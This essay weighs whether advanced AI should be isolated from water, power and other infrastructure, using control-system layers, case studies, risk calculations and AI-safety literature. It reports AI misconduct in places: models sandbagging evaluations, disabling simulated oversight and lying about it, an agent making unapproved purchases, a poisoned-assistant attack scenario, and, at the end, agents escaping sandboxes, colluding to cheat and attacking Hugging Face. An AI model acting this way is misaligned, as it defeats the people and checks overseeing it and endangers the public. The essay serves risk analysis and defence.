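# Should advanced AI be kept apart from physical infrastructure? Isolation, integration and dependence

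## What it means to isolate an AI from physical infrastructure

Critical infrastructure means the systems, such as energy, water, transport and communications, whose failure would seriously harm public safety or the economy. Software has controlled much of their equipment for decades. Vendors and laboratories now offer operators AI systems that forecast faults, answer engineers' questions, write control programs and, in some products, adjust the machinery directly. Some people think capable AI should be kept away from physical infrastructure, because access turns a fault or a hostile goal into a catastrophe. Others think operators should integrate AI under human control, because the benefits are large and full separation may be neither possible nor safe.

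A utility faces this disagreement when it has to decide whether to accept, refuse or limit an AI product it is offered. A water company might consider a learning system like the one in the vendor announcement *RLCore Unveils RLTune* (Water Online), which works alongside a plant's existing controls and keeps tuning the plant's performance. The company's own staff may disagree about whether to adopt it. In *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task*, also in Water Online, Gleb Tsipursky cites the director of Charlotte Water as describing employees who worry about AI while managers look for useful applications.

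Grid operators face the same choice, but each mistake could do more harm. At PJM, which runs the high-voltage grid across much of the eastern United States, the chief strategy officer sees uses for AI in forecasting, outage planning, monitoring transformer health and training operators. But *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* (Khan, 2026) also reports a limit: "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid". California's grid operator began with a modest pilot, described in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* (Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan), that uses large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to help coordinate planned maintenance. According to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, staff tested each of the pilot's four AI agents separately before connecting the system, because such models can invent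 answers.

These offers differ a good deal in what the AI could do to a pump or a breaker, so "should we let AI in?" is too broad a question. Asking a more precise one requires knowing how software controls equipment.

### From the sensor to the office

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment, as opposed to office computing (IT). At a water works, for example, a sensor in the outlet pipe measures how much chlorine remains in the water. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small rugged computer near the pipe, compares the measurement with a target value called the setpoint and speeds up or slows down the dosing pump. It repeats this cycle continuously, with nobody watching. A supervisory system collects readings from many such controllers and displays them to an operator, who can change the setpoint or switch the pump to manual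 control.

Engineers sort these layers with the Purdue model, which divides an organisation's computing into six levels, from 0 at the machinery to 5 at the corporate network. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and allied agencies, matches uses of AI to these levels and treats levels 4 and 5 together.

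| Purdue level | What sits there | At the water works | Example of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Chlorine sensor, dosing pump | Readings train predictive models or reveal unusual deviations |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and remote terminal units | The controller that sets the pump's speed | A small pre-trained model on the controller detects anomalies or holds a known safe state |
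| 2: local supervision | Supervisory control systems and operators' screens | The screen where the operator changes the setpoint | A model spots early signs of equipment trouble and alerts the operator |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Databases of past readings, production management | Months of dosing records | A model predicts when the pump will need maintenance, or recommends actions to operators |
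| 4 and 5: business and enterprise networks | Office and corporate systems | Chemical orders, staff email | Language models and agents streamline business processes; other models search office and plant data for threats |

CISA notes that predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, where they often use data exported from the plant. Each level takes something from the level above it as given. The pump runs at the speed the controller sets, the controller aims for the setpoint the operator enters, the operator relies on forecasts from the site's records, and the whole plant doses with the chemical the purchasing department buys. An AI at any level can therefore move equipment if it supplies something that people or machines further down accept without checking, so even an AI in the office is not necessarily harmless. Its distance from the machinery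 mostly gives people more time and more chances to notice a problem.

### Reading, recommending and changing

From here on, isolation means denying an AI any way to change a physical process, whether directly or through other systems. An air gap is narrower and means only that two systems have no network connection between them. People often use the two terms interchangeably, which causes much of the confusion in this debate.

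Integration means connecting an AI to a physical system so that the AI's outputs inform or control that system. Embedding is integration so deep that the system no longer works well without the AI. Bounded deployment falls between isolation and unrestricted integration, with deliberate limits on the AI's authority, its connections and the harm it can do. The term comes from *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey by researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. The limits it describes include narrow permissions, ways to roll an action back, and a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve an action before it is carried out.

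Three verbs put these arrangements in order.

| Arrangement | What the AI can read | What it can recommend | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | At most, exported copies of plant data | Nothing that staff act on at the plant without an independent check | Nothing |
| Bounded deployment | What its task needs | Actions within its task | Nothing without approval, or only settings within fixed limits |
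| Unrestricted integration | Anything | Anything | Anything the equipment allows |

*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes decision-support tools that give control-room staff insights and suggestions in real time. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) describes some similar tools, funded by the US Department of Energy under its Genesis Mission, that support operators in real time. A system that tunes a water plant's controls by itself goes further, because it makes changes rather than recommending them.

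The table has no row for embedding because embedding is a matter of dependence, which can grow at any degree of authority. A forecasting tool that only makes recommendations becomes embedded once the last person who could forecast without it has retired. But an AI with complete authority over a pump is not embedded if a switch returns the pump to its old program and that program still works.

### Two places for a barrier

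Isolating an AI from physical infrastructure can mean putting a barrier around the AI or around the infrastructure. A developer can do the first by running a model without tools on a machine with no internet connection, and a water company can do the second by removing remote access to its controllers.

Either kind of isolation can exist without the other. Sealing one model in a laboratory does not protect a plant whose controllers are on the open internet, where another model or a human intruder can find them. The water company's barrier leaves an AI outside it free to act on everything else, including the next town's water works and the company's own suppliers.

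A barrier around an AI has to cover every way out of one system, and only the system's operator can build it. Barriers around infrastructure have to hold at every site and against every AI, including those whose developers took no precautions, but each site's owner can build one without anyone else's cooperation. A country that relied only on barriers around AIs would be trusting all developers everywhere, while relying only on barriers around infrastructure would mean trusting thousands of utilities, many of them small.

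A barrier around a plant may have several AI systems inside it, even if the operator has never bought one. Some OT devices now come with AI built in, and CISA warns that these may need an internet connection to function. Staff also bring AI in. Thapa and colleagues use the term "shadow AI" for unapproved or undocumented use, such as when an engineer pastes a fault report into a public chatbot and asks for a fix.

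### Five cases

A definition like this is useful only if it gives answers in difficult cases. In all of them, it helps to ask what, apart from the AI itself, would stop a wrong or hostile output from changing the physical process. If nothing would, a path exists between the AI and that process, even if the wiring diagram doesn't show one.

An AI can be isolated from a plant even when a cable connects them. For example, a plant might send its sensor readings to an office server, where a model uses them to estimate next year's electricity bill, and nothing on the server can open a connection back. The cable means there is no air gap, but the AI cannot change anything at the plant. CISA favours this kind of one-way export for AI in general. The isolation is firmer if the link is one-way because the hardware can only transmit, which is hard to reverse, than if it depends on a firewall rule, which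 somebody can edit.

Whether a model counts as isolated also depends on how people use its output. If the same model predicts when a generator will fail, and the maintenance crew plans by its predictions, a bad prediction leads to a needless replacement or a missed breakdown. Data still flow only one way through the cable, but the model has become an adviser that influences the generator through the work schedule.

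The next case is an AI adviser whose advice is always accepted. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical example in which an electricity transmission company uses a vendor's AI assistant to sort incidents and support decisions. The assistant has no authority over any equipment, and a person approves every step. It draws on manuals, incident tickets and notes on the grid's layout, and an attacker corrupts one of these sources. The assistant then recommends a switching action that is unsafe but plausible, and an operator who is short of time and tired of alarms accepts it because it looks consistent with procedure. Other tools reuse the same false information, which delays containment.

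This company formally has a human in the loop, but the operator only relayed the AI's recommendations. An AI whose every recommendation is carried out is changing the process through someone else's hands. A log showing 100% acceptance doesn't prove that operators are merely relays, because they may check every recommendation and the advice may simply have been good. The company needs to know how often they accept *bad* advice, which it won't learn from ordinary days. It would have to slip in some recommendations it knows to be wrong and count how many the operators accept.

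An AI that writes controller code for a person to install raises a different difficulty. In *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion*, Kersting and Benndorf (2026) describe such a system, which they built at a Fraunhofer research institute in Germany for a demonstration plant that sorts chrome, red and black metal discs on a conveyor belt. Their assistant has four levels of access. It can give advice in text, write code on request, have the code compiled (translated into a form the controller can run, which catches syntax errors), and deploy it to the PLC. An engineer triggers compilation and must explicitly confirm deployment. In their example, the engineer asks for a new sequence of discs, compiles the code and deploys it, and the machine runs the sequence.

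If the deployment link were removed and the engineer carried the code to the controller on a memory stick, there would be an air gap, but the AI's work would still determine when the cylinders fire. So the absence of a cable is not sufficient for isolation either. Isolation would then depend entirely on the engineer's review, which *Vendor-Aware Industrial Agents* (2025), an earlier paper from the same project, makes mandatory. Successful compilation is weak evidence that the code works correctly, and Kersting and Benndorf point out that judging this takes expert review or tests with real hardware. They also found that they had to explain the machine's physical layout to the model, because the lists of signals and labels did not convey it. A reviewer who knows only the labels would lack the same information.

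Unlike advice, code also keeps running without the AI. Once the controller runs the program, any mistakes the AI made in it will continue to affect the pump, even if the engineer switches the AI off and disconnects it.

This is not confined to demonstration rigs. In *SemaPLC*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied a code-writing agent in a product environment of the robot maker KUKA and report a 45% gain in development efficiency. If many plants take code from one model, a flaw in the model can reach all of them, even if the plants are well isolated from each other. That would be a common-mode failure, in which several systems fail at once from a shared cause.

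A purchasing agent that orders chemicals for a plant works at level 4, with business systems such as invoicing, and may have no connection to OT. It still changes the treatment process if it orders the wrong concentration of a chemical, or too little of it. Vendors already describe something similar. Water Online's *Human-AI Integration Is Redefining Digital Water Management Operations* presents AI agents that coordinate a utility's business systems, with certain critical decisions left to people. Agents do make purchases nobody approved. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes how OpenAI's agent Operator bought goods for a user who had told it only to find the cheapest option, although OpenAI had trained it to ask before irreversible actions.

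The definition includes paths through other systems, so the purchasing agent is not isolated if the plant uses whatever arrives. If staff test each delivery before it enters the tank and keep enough stock to survive a late one, they interrupt that path, though only about as reliably as they carry out these precautions. Isolation is therefore a matter of degree wherever a person or a test stands between the AI and the equipment, and a utility cannot establish it by looking at its OT network alone. A definition that counted only electronic connections would be too narrow, because the plant would still count as isolated if the agent's order brought it the wrong chemical.

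The last case is an AI that has been granted no access to the plant but is on a network that reaches it. For example, a utility's head office might use an assistant to summarise email without authorising it to touch OT. The office network, however, has a route to the control system for engineers who work from home, and some of their passwords are in the email. Stix and colleagues define an affordance as a resource or opportunity in an AI's surroundings through which it can affect the world, and a permission as an authorisation to use an affordance. In their terms, the assistant has an affordance it has no permission to use.

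Isolation concerns an AI's affordances, meaning the actions its environment makes possible. An instruction not to use a route leaves the route in place, and a system that malfunctions or pursues a goal of its own may not follow the instruction. Both of the main reports on the subject count access that an AI could gain as well as access it already has. Stix and colleagues include access that a future AI "could independently acquire", and the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes settings where AI systems "have or can gain" the access to cause harm. So the email assistant is not isolated. How much this matters depends on its abilities, since a stronger model may easily find a route that a weak one never would, and the utility can replace one with the other without changing any wiring.

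### What isolation is meant to prevent

The gravest outcome in this debate is loss of control, in which AI operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree widely about its likelihood. Some find it implausible, while others take seriously the possibility that it could even lead to human extinction. They write that loss of control would require an AI with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives it the opportunity. Isolation changes the environment, but not the AI's capabilities or propensity to cause harm.

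Most of what could go wrong at a plant falls far short of loss of control. If an AI sets the chlorine dose too high and the shift operator switches the pump to manual, the utility has had a malfunction but kept control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes ways of losing control, including failing to set goals and failing to sense, decide or intervene well enough to reach them. Neither failure has occurred when the operator sees the reading and has a working switch.

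An AI's access to infrastructure does no harm by itself. Stix and colleagues call the event that turns access into harm the catalyst, which may be misalignment, where the AI pursues a wrong goal, or a malfunction. They expect occasional malfunctions even if researchers solve misalignment. A utility can therefore have reason to restrict an AI's access whether or not it expects machines to turn hostile.

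AI cannot be completely separated from the infrastructure it depends on, because it runs on power, water and data centres, and on the people who maintain them. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) covers both the threat that AI's demand poses to the grid and the use of machine learning to plan new grid connections. The definition of isolation has to refer to paths other than an AI's ordinary consumption. Otherwise it would exclude every existing AI, since a data centre alters the load on the grid whenever it starts a large job. Because AI relies on this infrastructure, people can use an emergency shut-off as a last resort, cutting the computing, network or power on which an out-of-control AI runs. If a utility has embedded the AI in its own operations, the shut-off would also interrupt the service that the AI was helping to run.

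## The argument that isolation limits catastrophic harm

The case for keeping capable AI away from power grids and water works rests on four premises:

1. To do large physical harm, an AI needs some means of acting on physical systems.
2. An AI that an operator has connected to its equipment has such a means already, without having to attack anything.
3. Nobody can yet show that a capable AI will neither malfunction nor pursue a wrong goal.
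4. Operators can withhold access at an acceptable cost.

If all four premises are true, operators should withhold access, at least until someone can give the assurance that is missing today. A person can accept this without thinking that a disaster is likely. But the premises do not establish how much isolation reduces the risk. If an AI could do the same harm by another route, a utility that refused it access would give up the benefits for little added safety.

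### Acting on the physical world

The claim that harm requires a physical means seems indisputable, since a model sealed inside a computer cannot poison anyone's water. How much follows from that claim is less clear.

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND, an American research organisation, tried to work out how an AI could kill every human. They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then looked for one that would refute this. The collapse of society did not count, as Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team also considered only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try.

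Vermeer and his colleagues considered whether an AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate heating of the climate. They judged that nuclear war would fall short. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, Vermeer writes, the explosions would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.

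Disease was harder to dismiss. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for humanity to recover. A combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone, but the AI would then have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. In passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the researchers conclude that they can neither rule out extinction by disease nor say whether it is likely.

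Heating the climate came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Carbon dioxide would not be enough, but factories can make gases that trap far more heat and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic produced each year, would leave nowhere on Earth habitable. The team called this a true extinction threat but found it unclear how AI would play a key part in it.

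From the three scenarios they derived four things that an AI would need. It would have to have extinction as its objective, be able to integrate with key cyber-physical systems (machinery under computer control), persuade or deceive people for long enough to succeed, and keep running without human maintainers. Vermeer writes that an AI lacking any of the four would fail.

This result strongly supports the idea that control of machinery matters, since an AI without it would fail however hostile its goal. But the machinery in RAND's scenarios is mostly missile launchers and chemical works, so a government acting on the result would make guarding chemical manufacturing a much higher priority than guarding the pumps at municipal water plants.

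The study also limits what advocates of isolation can claim. "None of our AI-initiated extinction scenarios could happen by accident," Vermeer writes. A faulty dosing controller, for example, will not end the human species. If isolation is meant to protect people from malfunctions as well as from hostile goals, the case for it has to rest on disasters that fall short of extinction but are much easier to cause, such as a city losing safe water or a region losing power in winter.

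In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory objected that RAND's study tested only three methods and gave no reason why an AI much cleverer than the researchers would keep to them. Some commenters defended RAND, pointing out that the narrow scope was deliberate and arguing that a critic who thinks there are other methods should name one. That is a fair demand, but failing to name a method does not prove that none exists.

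The Observatory's other objection, that conquerors seldom kill everyone, is stronger. The bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the Dutch population of 9 million, and the country surrendered. An AI that took control this way could cause extinction later, by any means and at any pace, so it would need far less force at the outset. But the Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded and could bomb other cities. The example shows that an attacker with physical force may need to use very little of it, but it doesn't show that an attacker without any could succeed.

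The strongest objection to the premise is that an AI could act through people. The Observatory imagines an AI that hacks banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and hires whoever it needs. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) also describes a rogue AI paying people to do physical work. Strictly speaking, the premise still holds, because the people hired are then the means of acting. But it is less useful to a utility, because an AI disconnected from the utility's valves could still pay a contractor to turn one.

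Advocates of isolation can reply that contractors are a poor substitute for a control network. They are slow, they may refuse or go to the police, and they have to get past site security. A connected AI can send a thousand commands in a second that all look routine. Isolation therefore removes the route that is fastest and hardest to notice, even if it leaves others.

Those other routes are multiplying. A RAND paper on robotics warns that millions of robots may be "a software update away" from giving bodies to AI-enabled adversaries. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that blocking an essential step lowers the risk from one pathway, but that anyone who claims overall risk has fallen must also examine the alternatives.

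### Access without an attack

An intruder who wants to raise the chlorine dose in a town's water has to find the controller, get through the firewall and learn which command changes the dose. An AI that the utility has connected to run the dosing can already send that command, and the command wouldn't look like an attack. In a scenario from another RAND study, AI controls robots and drones as well as the control systems for water and power supplies. If operators have already connected AI to those systems, it wouldn't need to break into them.

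The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) names three features of an AI's surroundings that bear on loss of control: criticality, access and permissions. Two systems at the same water company can differ on all three.

| Factor | What it covers | Chatbot that answers customers' questions | AI that sets the chlorine dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticality | The importance of the systems the AI interacts with | Low | High |
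| Access | The resources and channels through which it can affect the world | The chat window | The plant's control network |
| Permissions | The specific actions it has authorisation to take | Writing replies | Changing the setpoint |

Isolation limits an AI's access to a water supply, but it cannot make the supply less critical, since the town needs water whatever software runs the plant. Withdrawing only a permission protects a utility less than isolation does, as the case of the email assistant showed.

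How critical an AI deployment is depends on its task as well as its setting. Stix and colleagues compare two military uses of AI, one that transliterates archival documents and one in a targeting system. Only the targeting system is what they call a high-stakes deployment, where a malfunction would have severe effects and would be likely to cascade because of complexity and lack of time. By the same test, an AI that translates old manuals for a power company is not a high-stakes deployment, and a rule against "AI in critical infrastructure" would be badly written if it covered that use.

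Opponents of isolation can accept all this and still deny that access gives an AI the means to do *large* harm. A dosing pump has a maximum speed, its tank holds a limited amount of chemical, and a simple relay with no software can cut the power if the reading goes too high. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) recommends such conventional, non-AI safeguards, together with human oversight, for any target with high potential for damage. It also recommends a non-AI backup system where people can't easily correct the AI or take it offline. The RAND paper on robotics also expresses some confidence in existing good practice for computer-controlled machinery, provided that people apply it properly.

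This objection is hard to answer for a single plant, because if the AI cannot alter the relay, the relay limits the harm whether the AI is faulty, hostile or under an attacker's control. It is easier to answer for many sites. An AI product that controls thousands of pumps and batteries could switch them all at once, which could unbalance a grid even if each action stayed within its local limit. Some processes also leave people no time to step in, and the 2021 guide gives the operation of nuclear power plants as an example. So the premise holds for unrestricted integration and for AI that spans many sites, but it is close to false for one machine behind a hard limit.

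### Malfunctions and wrong goals

The argument's best-supported premise is that nobody can guarantee a capable AI will behave as intended. Bengio and colleagues conclude that developers have techniques for reducing AI failures but that none can yet ensure the reliability critical domains require. They also describe preventing misalignment as an open scientific problem.

Testing can't currently fill the gap, because models now regularly recognize test prompts as tests. In some experiments, models that were told that high scores on a capability test would lead to restrictions scored lower than usual. In another, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. If a model can tell a water company's trial from ordinary service, the trial's results may not carry over.

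But nobody can guarantee that a shift operator will be reliable either. People fall asleep, make typing errors and occasionally bear grudges, and conventional control programs have bugs. Engineers know that relays sometimes stick, so they find out how often this happens and install a second one. Requiring a guarantee against any malfunction or wrong goal before granting access to a plant would exclude human operators and conventional software too.

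This objection defeats the premise as stated. Advocates of isolation would do better to argue that nobody can yet show that a capable AI's failures would be rare enough and contained enough. That standard is lower than perfection, and somebody may one day meet it. Engineers have long records of how relays and operators fail, and an operator who misreads a screen in one town doesn't cause the same mistake in the next. A model used at many plants, however, may fail at all of them in the same way, and when the vendor replaces it, the old version's record is much less useful to the utility.

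Stix and colleagues argue that the danger will grow as AI systems become more capable and companies and governments see more to gain from using them in sensitive places with wide permissions. An advanced AI may also obtain such access for itself. In either case, they argue, some AI will eventually have, or be able to get, everything it needs to cause loss of control except a catalyst. They call this a "state of vulnerability" and compare it to sitting on a powder keg.

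Solving misalignment would remove one catalyst for loss of control but leave another, malfunctions. Stix and colleagues give the example of a fault that users found in the GPT-2 and GPT-3 language models. When asked what a very rare string of text referred to, the model explained the word "distribute". Nobody had foreseen this, and Stix and colleagues doubt that anyone could prove in advance that a complex AI will never produce a comparable surprise while in service. They therefore invoke the precautionary principle and conclude that society should assume that a state of vulnerability eventually leads to loss of control. They write that "every deployment is a roll of the dice" because any change in an AI's abilities, setting or permissions reopens the question of whether it will malfunction.

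Recent evidence supports the first steps of this argument. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that the length of tasks AI agents can complete on their own had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The products vendors now offer to utilities show that the commercial pressure is real too.

The weak point in Stix and colleagues' argument is the claim that a catalyst will "eventually" lead to loss of control. They give no probabilities, so "eventually" could mean within a decade or within ten thousand years. If the chance is 1% every year, the chance of losing control within a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. At 0.1% a year, it is about 10%. Any constant chance above zero makes loss of control certain in the long run, but safeguards could lower the chance over time. If it started at 1% and halved each year, the total for all time would stay below 2%. Loss of control is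 therefore certain only if safety work fails to reduce the danger fast enough, and Stix and colleagues haven't shown that it will fail.

It is also doubtful that a plain malfunction would be enough to cause loss of control. The argument is partly true by definition, because a "state of vulnerability" means one in which a catalyst would lead to loss of control. But a model that merely produces nonsense doesn't resist being switched off, so people can easily regain control. For a malfunction to be enough, the damage would have to spread faster than people could act, as it might in a cascading blackout, or the service would have to depend on the AI so heavily that nobody dared to turn it off. Stix and colleagues use "loss of control" for both disasters that people could contain at great cost and human extinction. A malfunction could plausibly cause a containable disaster, but extinction is less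 plausible, because RAND found that it would not happen unless some actor intended it.

They also think that society might be able to keep the danger in check indefinitely with thorough testing before deployment, close monitoring and emergency plans that people can carry out quickly. An operator could therefore accept every step of their argument and still choose integration with strong safeguards over isolation.

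### The price of keeping AI out

Vermeer thinks AI could cause human extinction but still rejects shutting it down as a precaution. Vermeer argues that a shutdown would make sense only if people cared little about AI's benefits, and that they care a great deal.

Keeping AI away from pumps and breakers is a far smaller step than shutting it down. A utility that does this can still use a model to analyze exported data, as long as staff check the results independently before acting on them. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes a similar division for AI in general, halting work on systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, and instead building powerful tools that stay under human control. Waiting is also easier to reverse than adopting, because a water company that declines an AI controller this year can install one next year but would find it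 harder to return to manual operation after letting its skills lapse.

Withholding access is likely to become harder to sustain. Bengio and colleagues expect competition to push organisations to cut back on safeguards, including limits on access and permissions, when these are costly or slow to develop. Stix and colleagues call avoiding the state of vulnerability the most robust course open to society, but implausible under economic and strategic pressure. If they are right about the pressure, their preferred remedy will not last. Most utilities may be able to withhold access today but not in five years, when the models are better and neighbouring utilities have connected theirs.

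The drawbacks of isolation also depend on exactly what people want to forbid. Jennifer Sensiba, in CleanTechnica's *A Better Way To Look At AI Safety*, suggests an outright ban on AI control of critical infrastructure, such as power generation, gas lines and water treatment. Sensiba borrows the reasoning from emergency management, where a hazard causes a disaster only if it meets something vulnerable, so a landslide where nobody lives is not a disaster. Even if developers can't guarantee that no rogue AI will appear, governments can still keep it away from what it could damage. Inspectors already visit most of these sites regularly, so Sensiba expects that they could detect unlawful AI without much extra difficulty. That is plausible for an AI running in the control room, but less so for an ordinary control program that an AI wrote, which may look like any other program once an engineer has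 installed it.

*Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification* (2024) contains a broader prohibition on any AI system whose failure could have catastrophic consequences, including widespread loss of life. Operators would have to end existing deployments immediately. Because the prohibition makes no allowance for how unlikely those consequences are, a strict reader could apply it to nearly any AI with authority over a large dam or chemical plant.

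Other writers want proof of safety before deployment. Aguirre would require the most capable and dangerous systems to come with extensive guarantees of safety and controllability before anyone deploys them in any setting. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside want developers to supply positive evidence of safety, because precautions shouldn't have to wait for evidence of danger. They would allow no AI in high-risk settings until its safety has been conclusively demonstrated. They would not deploy AI at all where shutting it down could be extremely costly or infeasible, and they give critical infrastructure as an example. This stricter rule is aimed at dependence, so it would seem not to apply to a plant that could shut off its AI at any moment and keep running.

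Stix and colleagues take the danger seriously. They would reject a few uses of AI, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards. For power and water, they recommend limits and forgoing some deployments. They do not call for a general ban or a burden of proof.

As long as nobody can meet it, a burden of proof keeps AI out as effectively as a ban would. If the evidence improved, a developer who could show that a dosing controller fails rarely and harmlessly would gain access under a burden of proof, but under a ban the legislature would first have to change the law. Since the argument for isolation depends on nobody being able to show such safety yet, it supports a burden of proof. To justify a permanent ban, its advocates would also have to claim that nobody will ever be able to show it, or that people would be too easily persuaded that somebody had.

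### How much isolation buys

A simple calculation shows what isolation could achieve and when it would stop working:

chance of catastrophe = chance of a catalyst × chance of access × chance of failing to stop it

The chance of access is the chance that the AI can reach the equipment once a catalyst has occurred, and the last factor is the chance that people then fail to stop it in time. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of a dangerous malfunction or wrong goal during its service life. The operator has connected it to the equipment, so the chance of access is 100%. If people would fail to stop it half the time, the chance of catastrophe is 1% × 100% × 50%, or 0.5%. If isolating the AI cuts the chance of access to 20%, the chance of catastrophe falls to 0.1%, a fifth of what it was.

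These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Published forecasts can't replace them. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), 272 experts surveyed by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland put a one-in-five chance on AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing mass harm within five years. That estimate covers all AI and every route to harm, so it is little help in estimating the risk from a single system at a single utility.

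The 20% represents the chance that an isolated AI reaches the equipment anyway, by breaking in, persuading someone to connect it, or using a path the operator has overlooked. As AI gets better at bypassing isolation, that chance rises and the benefit of isolation shrinks.

| Chance that an isolated AI gets access anyway | Chance of catastrophe with isolation | Reduction compared with a connected AI |
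|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% | 0.4 percentage points |
| 40% | 0.2% | 0.3 |
| 60% | 0.3% | 0.2 |
| 80% | 0.4% | 0.1 |
| 100% | 0.5% | None |

In the last row, the operator bears all the drawbacks of isolation and gains nothing from it. The real risk could be higher than the table shows, because an AI that can get into a well-guarded plant is probably also harder to stop. If the chance of failing to stop it rose from 50% to 90%, the chance of catastrophe would be 0.9% with or without isolation.

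Sienicki and Sienicki warn against multiplying capability, autonomy, access and similar factors in one universal formula, because it hides differences between mechanisms. Here, a single 1% for the catalyst combines two kinds of failure that isolation affects very differently. An AI pursuing a wrong goal may look for a way in. An AI that merely malfunctions usually won't, so the barrier can hold against it however capable the model is. Suppose half of the 1% is plain malfunction, isolation stops all of it, and an AI with a wrong goal always gets in. The chance of catastrophe is then 0.5% × 100% × 50%, or 0.25%, so isolation still halves the original risk of 0.5%.

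The formula also gives no reason to prefer isolation to other precautions. If the operator left the AI connected but cut the chance of failing to stop it from 50% to 10%, the result would again be 0.1%. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) recommends fail-safe mechanisms for power grids and supply chains, called circuit breakers, to keep an AI's effects from cascading. These protect the grid whether the AI broke in or the operator connected it. Stopping the AI itself depends on where it runs. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis consider it relatively straightforward to shut down a system confined to data centres, but are unsure whether anyone could shut down one that had spread across personal computers. An operator who isolated the AI and also cut the chance of failing to stop it to 10% would reduce the figure to 1% × 20% × 10%, or 0.02%.

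Where today's models belong in the table is uncertain. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists gaining access to real-world systems among the things AI would have to get much better at before it could escape human control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in August, also judges current capabilities insufficient for loss of control, but reports growing evidence of the abilities that would contribute to it. It singles out models with advanced hacking skills, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, for continuous monitoring. A month earlier, an OpenAI model had broken out of its containment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Axios reported. The breach shows that a model can get into a system without permission, which a utility that isolates its AI assumes won't happen at its own plant. Tests against industrial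 control systems are better evidence of what an AI could do to a water works.

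## Whether the separation can hold against a capable AI

In the three-factor calculation, isolation is worth having only if the chance that an isolated AI reaches the equipment anyway stays well below 100%. Nobody has measured that chance, but we have considerable evidence, much of it from 2026, about how particular barriers have performed. Barriers around AI systems have a poor recent record. Those around plants range from nearly useless to very good, depending mostly on whether they rely on software alone.

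### Confining the AI itself

The idea of locking up a dangerous AI comes from philosophy. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. Bostrom returned to the problem in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) summarises that book as arguing that a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, could outsmart any containment, so people need robust control measures before they build one.

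The main objection to confinement is that a useful AI has to communicate with someone. An AI that sends out nothing is safe but useless. Once people read its answers and act on them, an AI that predicts people well could choose its answers for their effect on what people do. Confinement then depends on the judgement of whoever reads the output, however strict the physical isolation.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, tried to demonstrate this from 2002 onwards by playing the AI in text conversations with volunteers who were supposed to keep it contained. Some let it out and others did not, and Yudkowsky never published the transcripts. The exercise therefore shows that a person playing the AI can sometimes persuade someone to release it, but gives little indication of how often.

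The objection is strongest when the AI answers in prose or code. Suppose a confined model may only pick a pump's setpoint, once a day, from sixteen values that engineers have judged safe. Each choice carries log₂16 = 4 bits, so in a year the model can send out 4 × 365 = 1,460 bits, roughly a 180-character text message. It could hardly persuade anyone to do anything that way. A controller program is far longer, and its reviewer may miss something in it. Confinement therefore weakens gradually as the model is allowed to communicate more, and an operator can decide how much to allow, though tighter limits make the AI less useful.

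In July 2026 isolation failed first at the technical barriers, not at the human guard that philosophers had mostly worried about. OpenAI was testing AI agents on hacking exercises, each in its own sandbox, a computing environment meant to contain a program's actions. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with Redwood Research, another AI safety group, and found that roughly 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate, though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that between 7 and 13 July the agents helped one another cheat on the exercises, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

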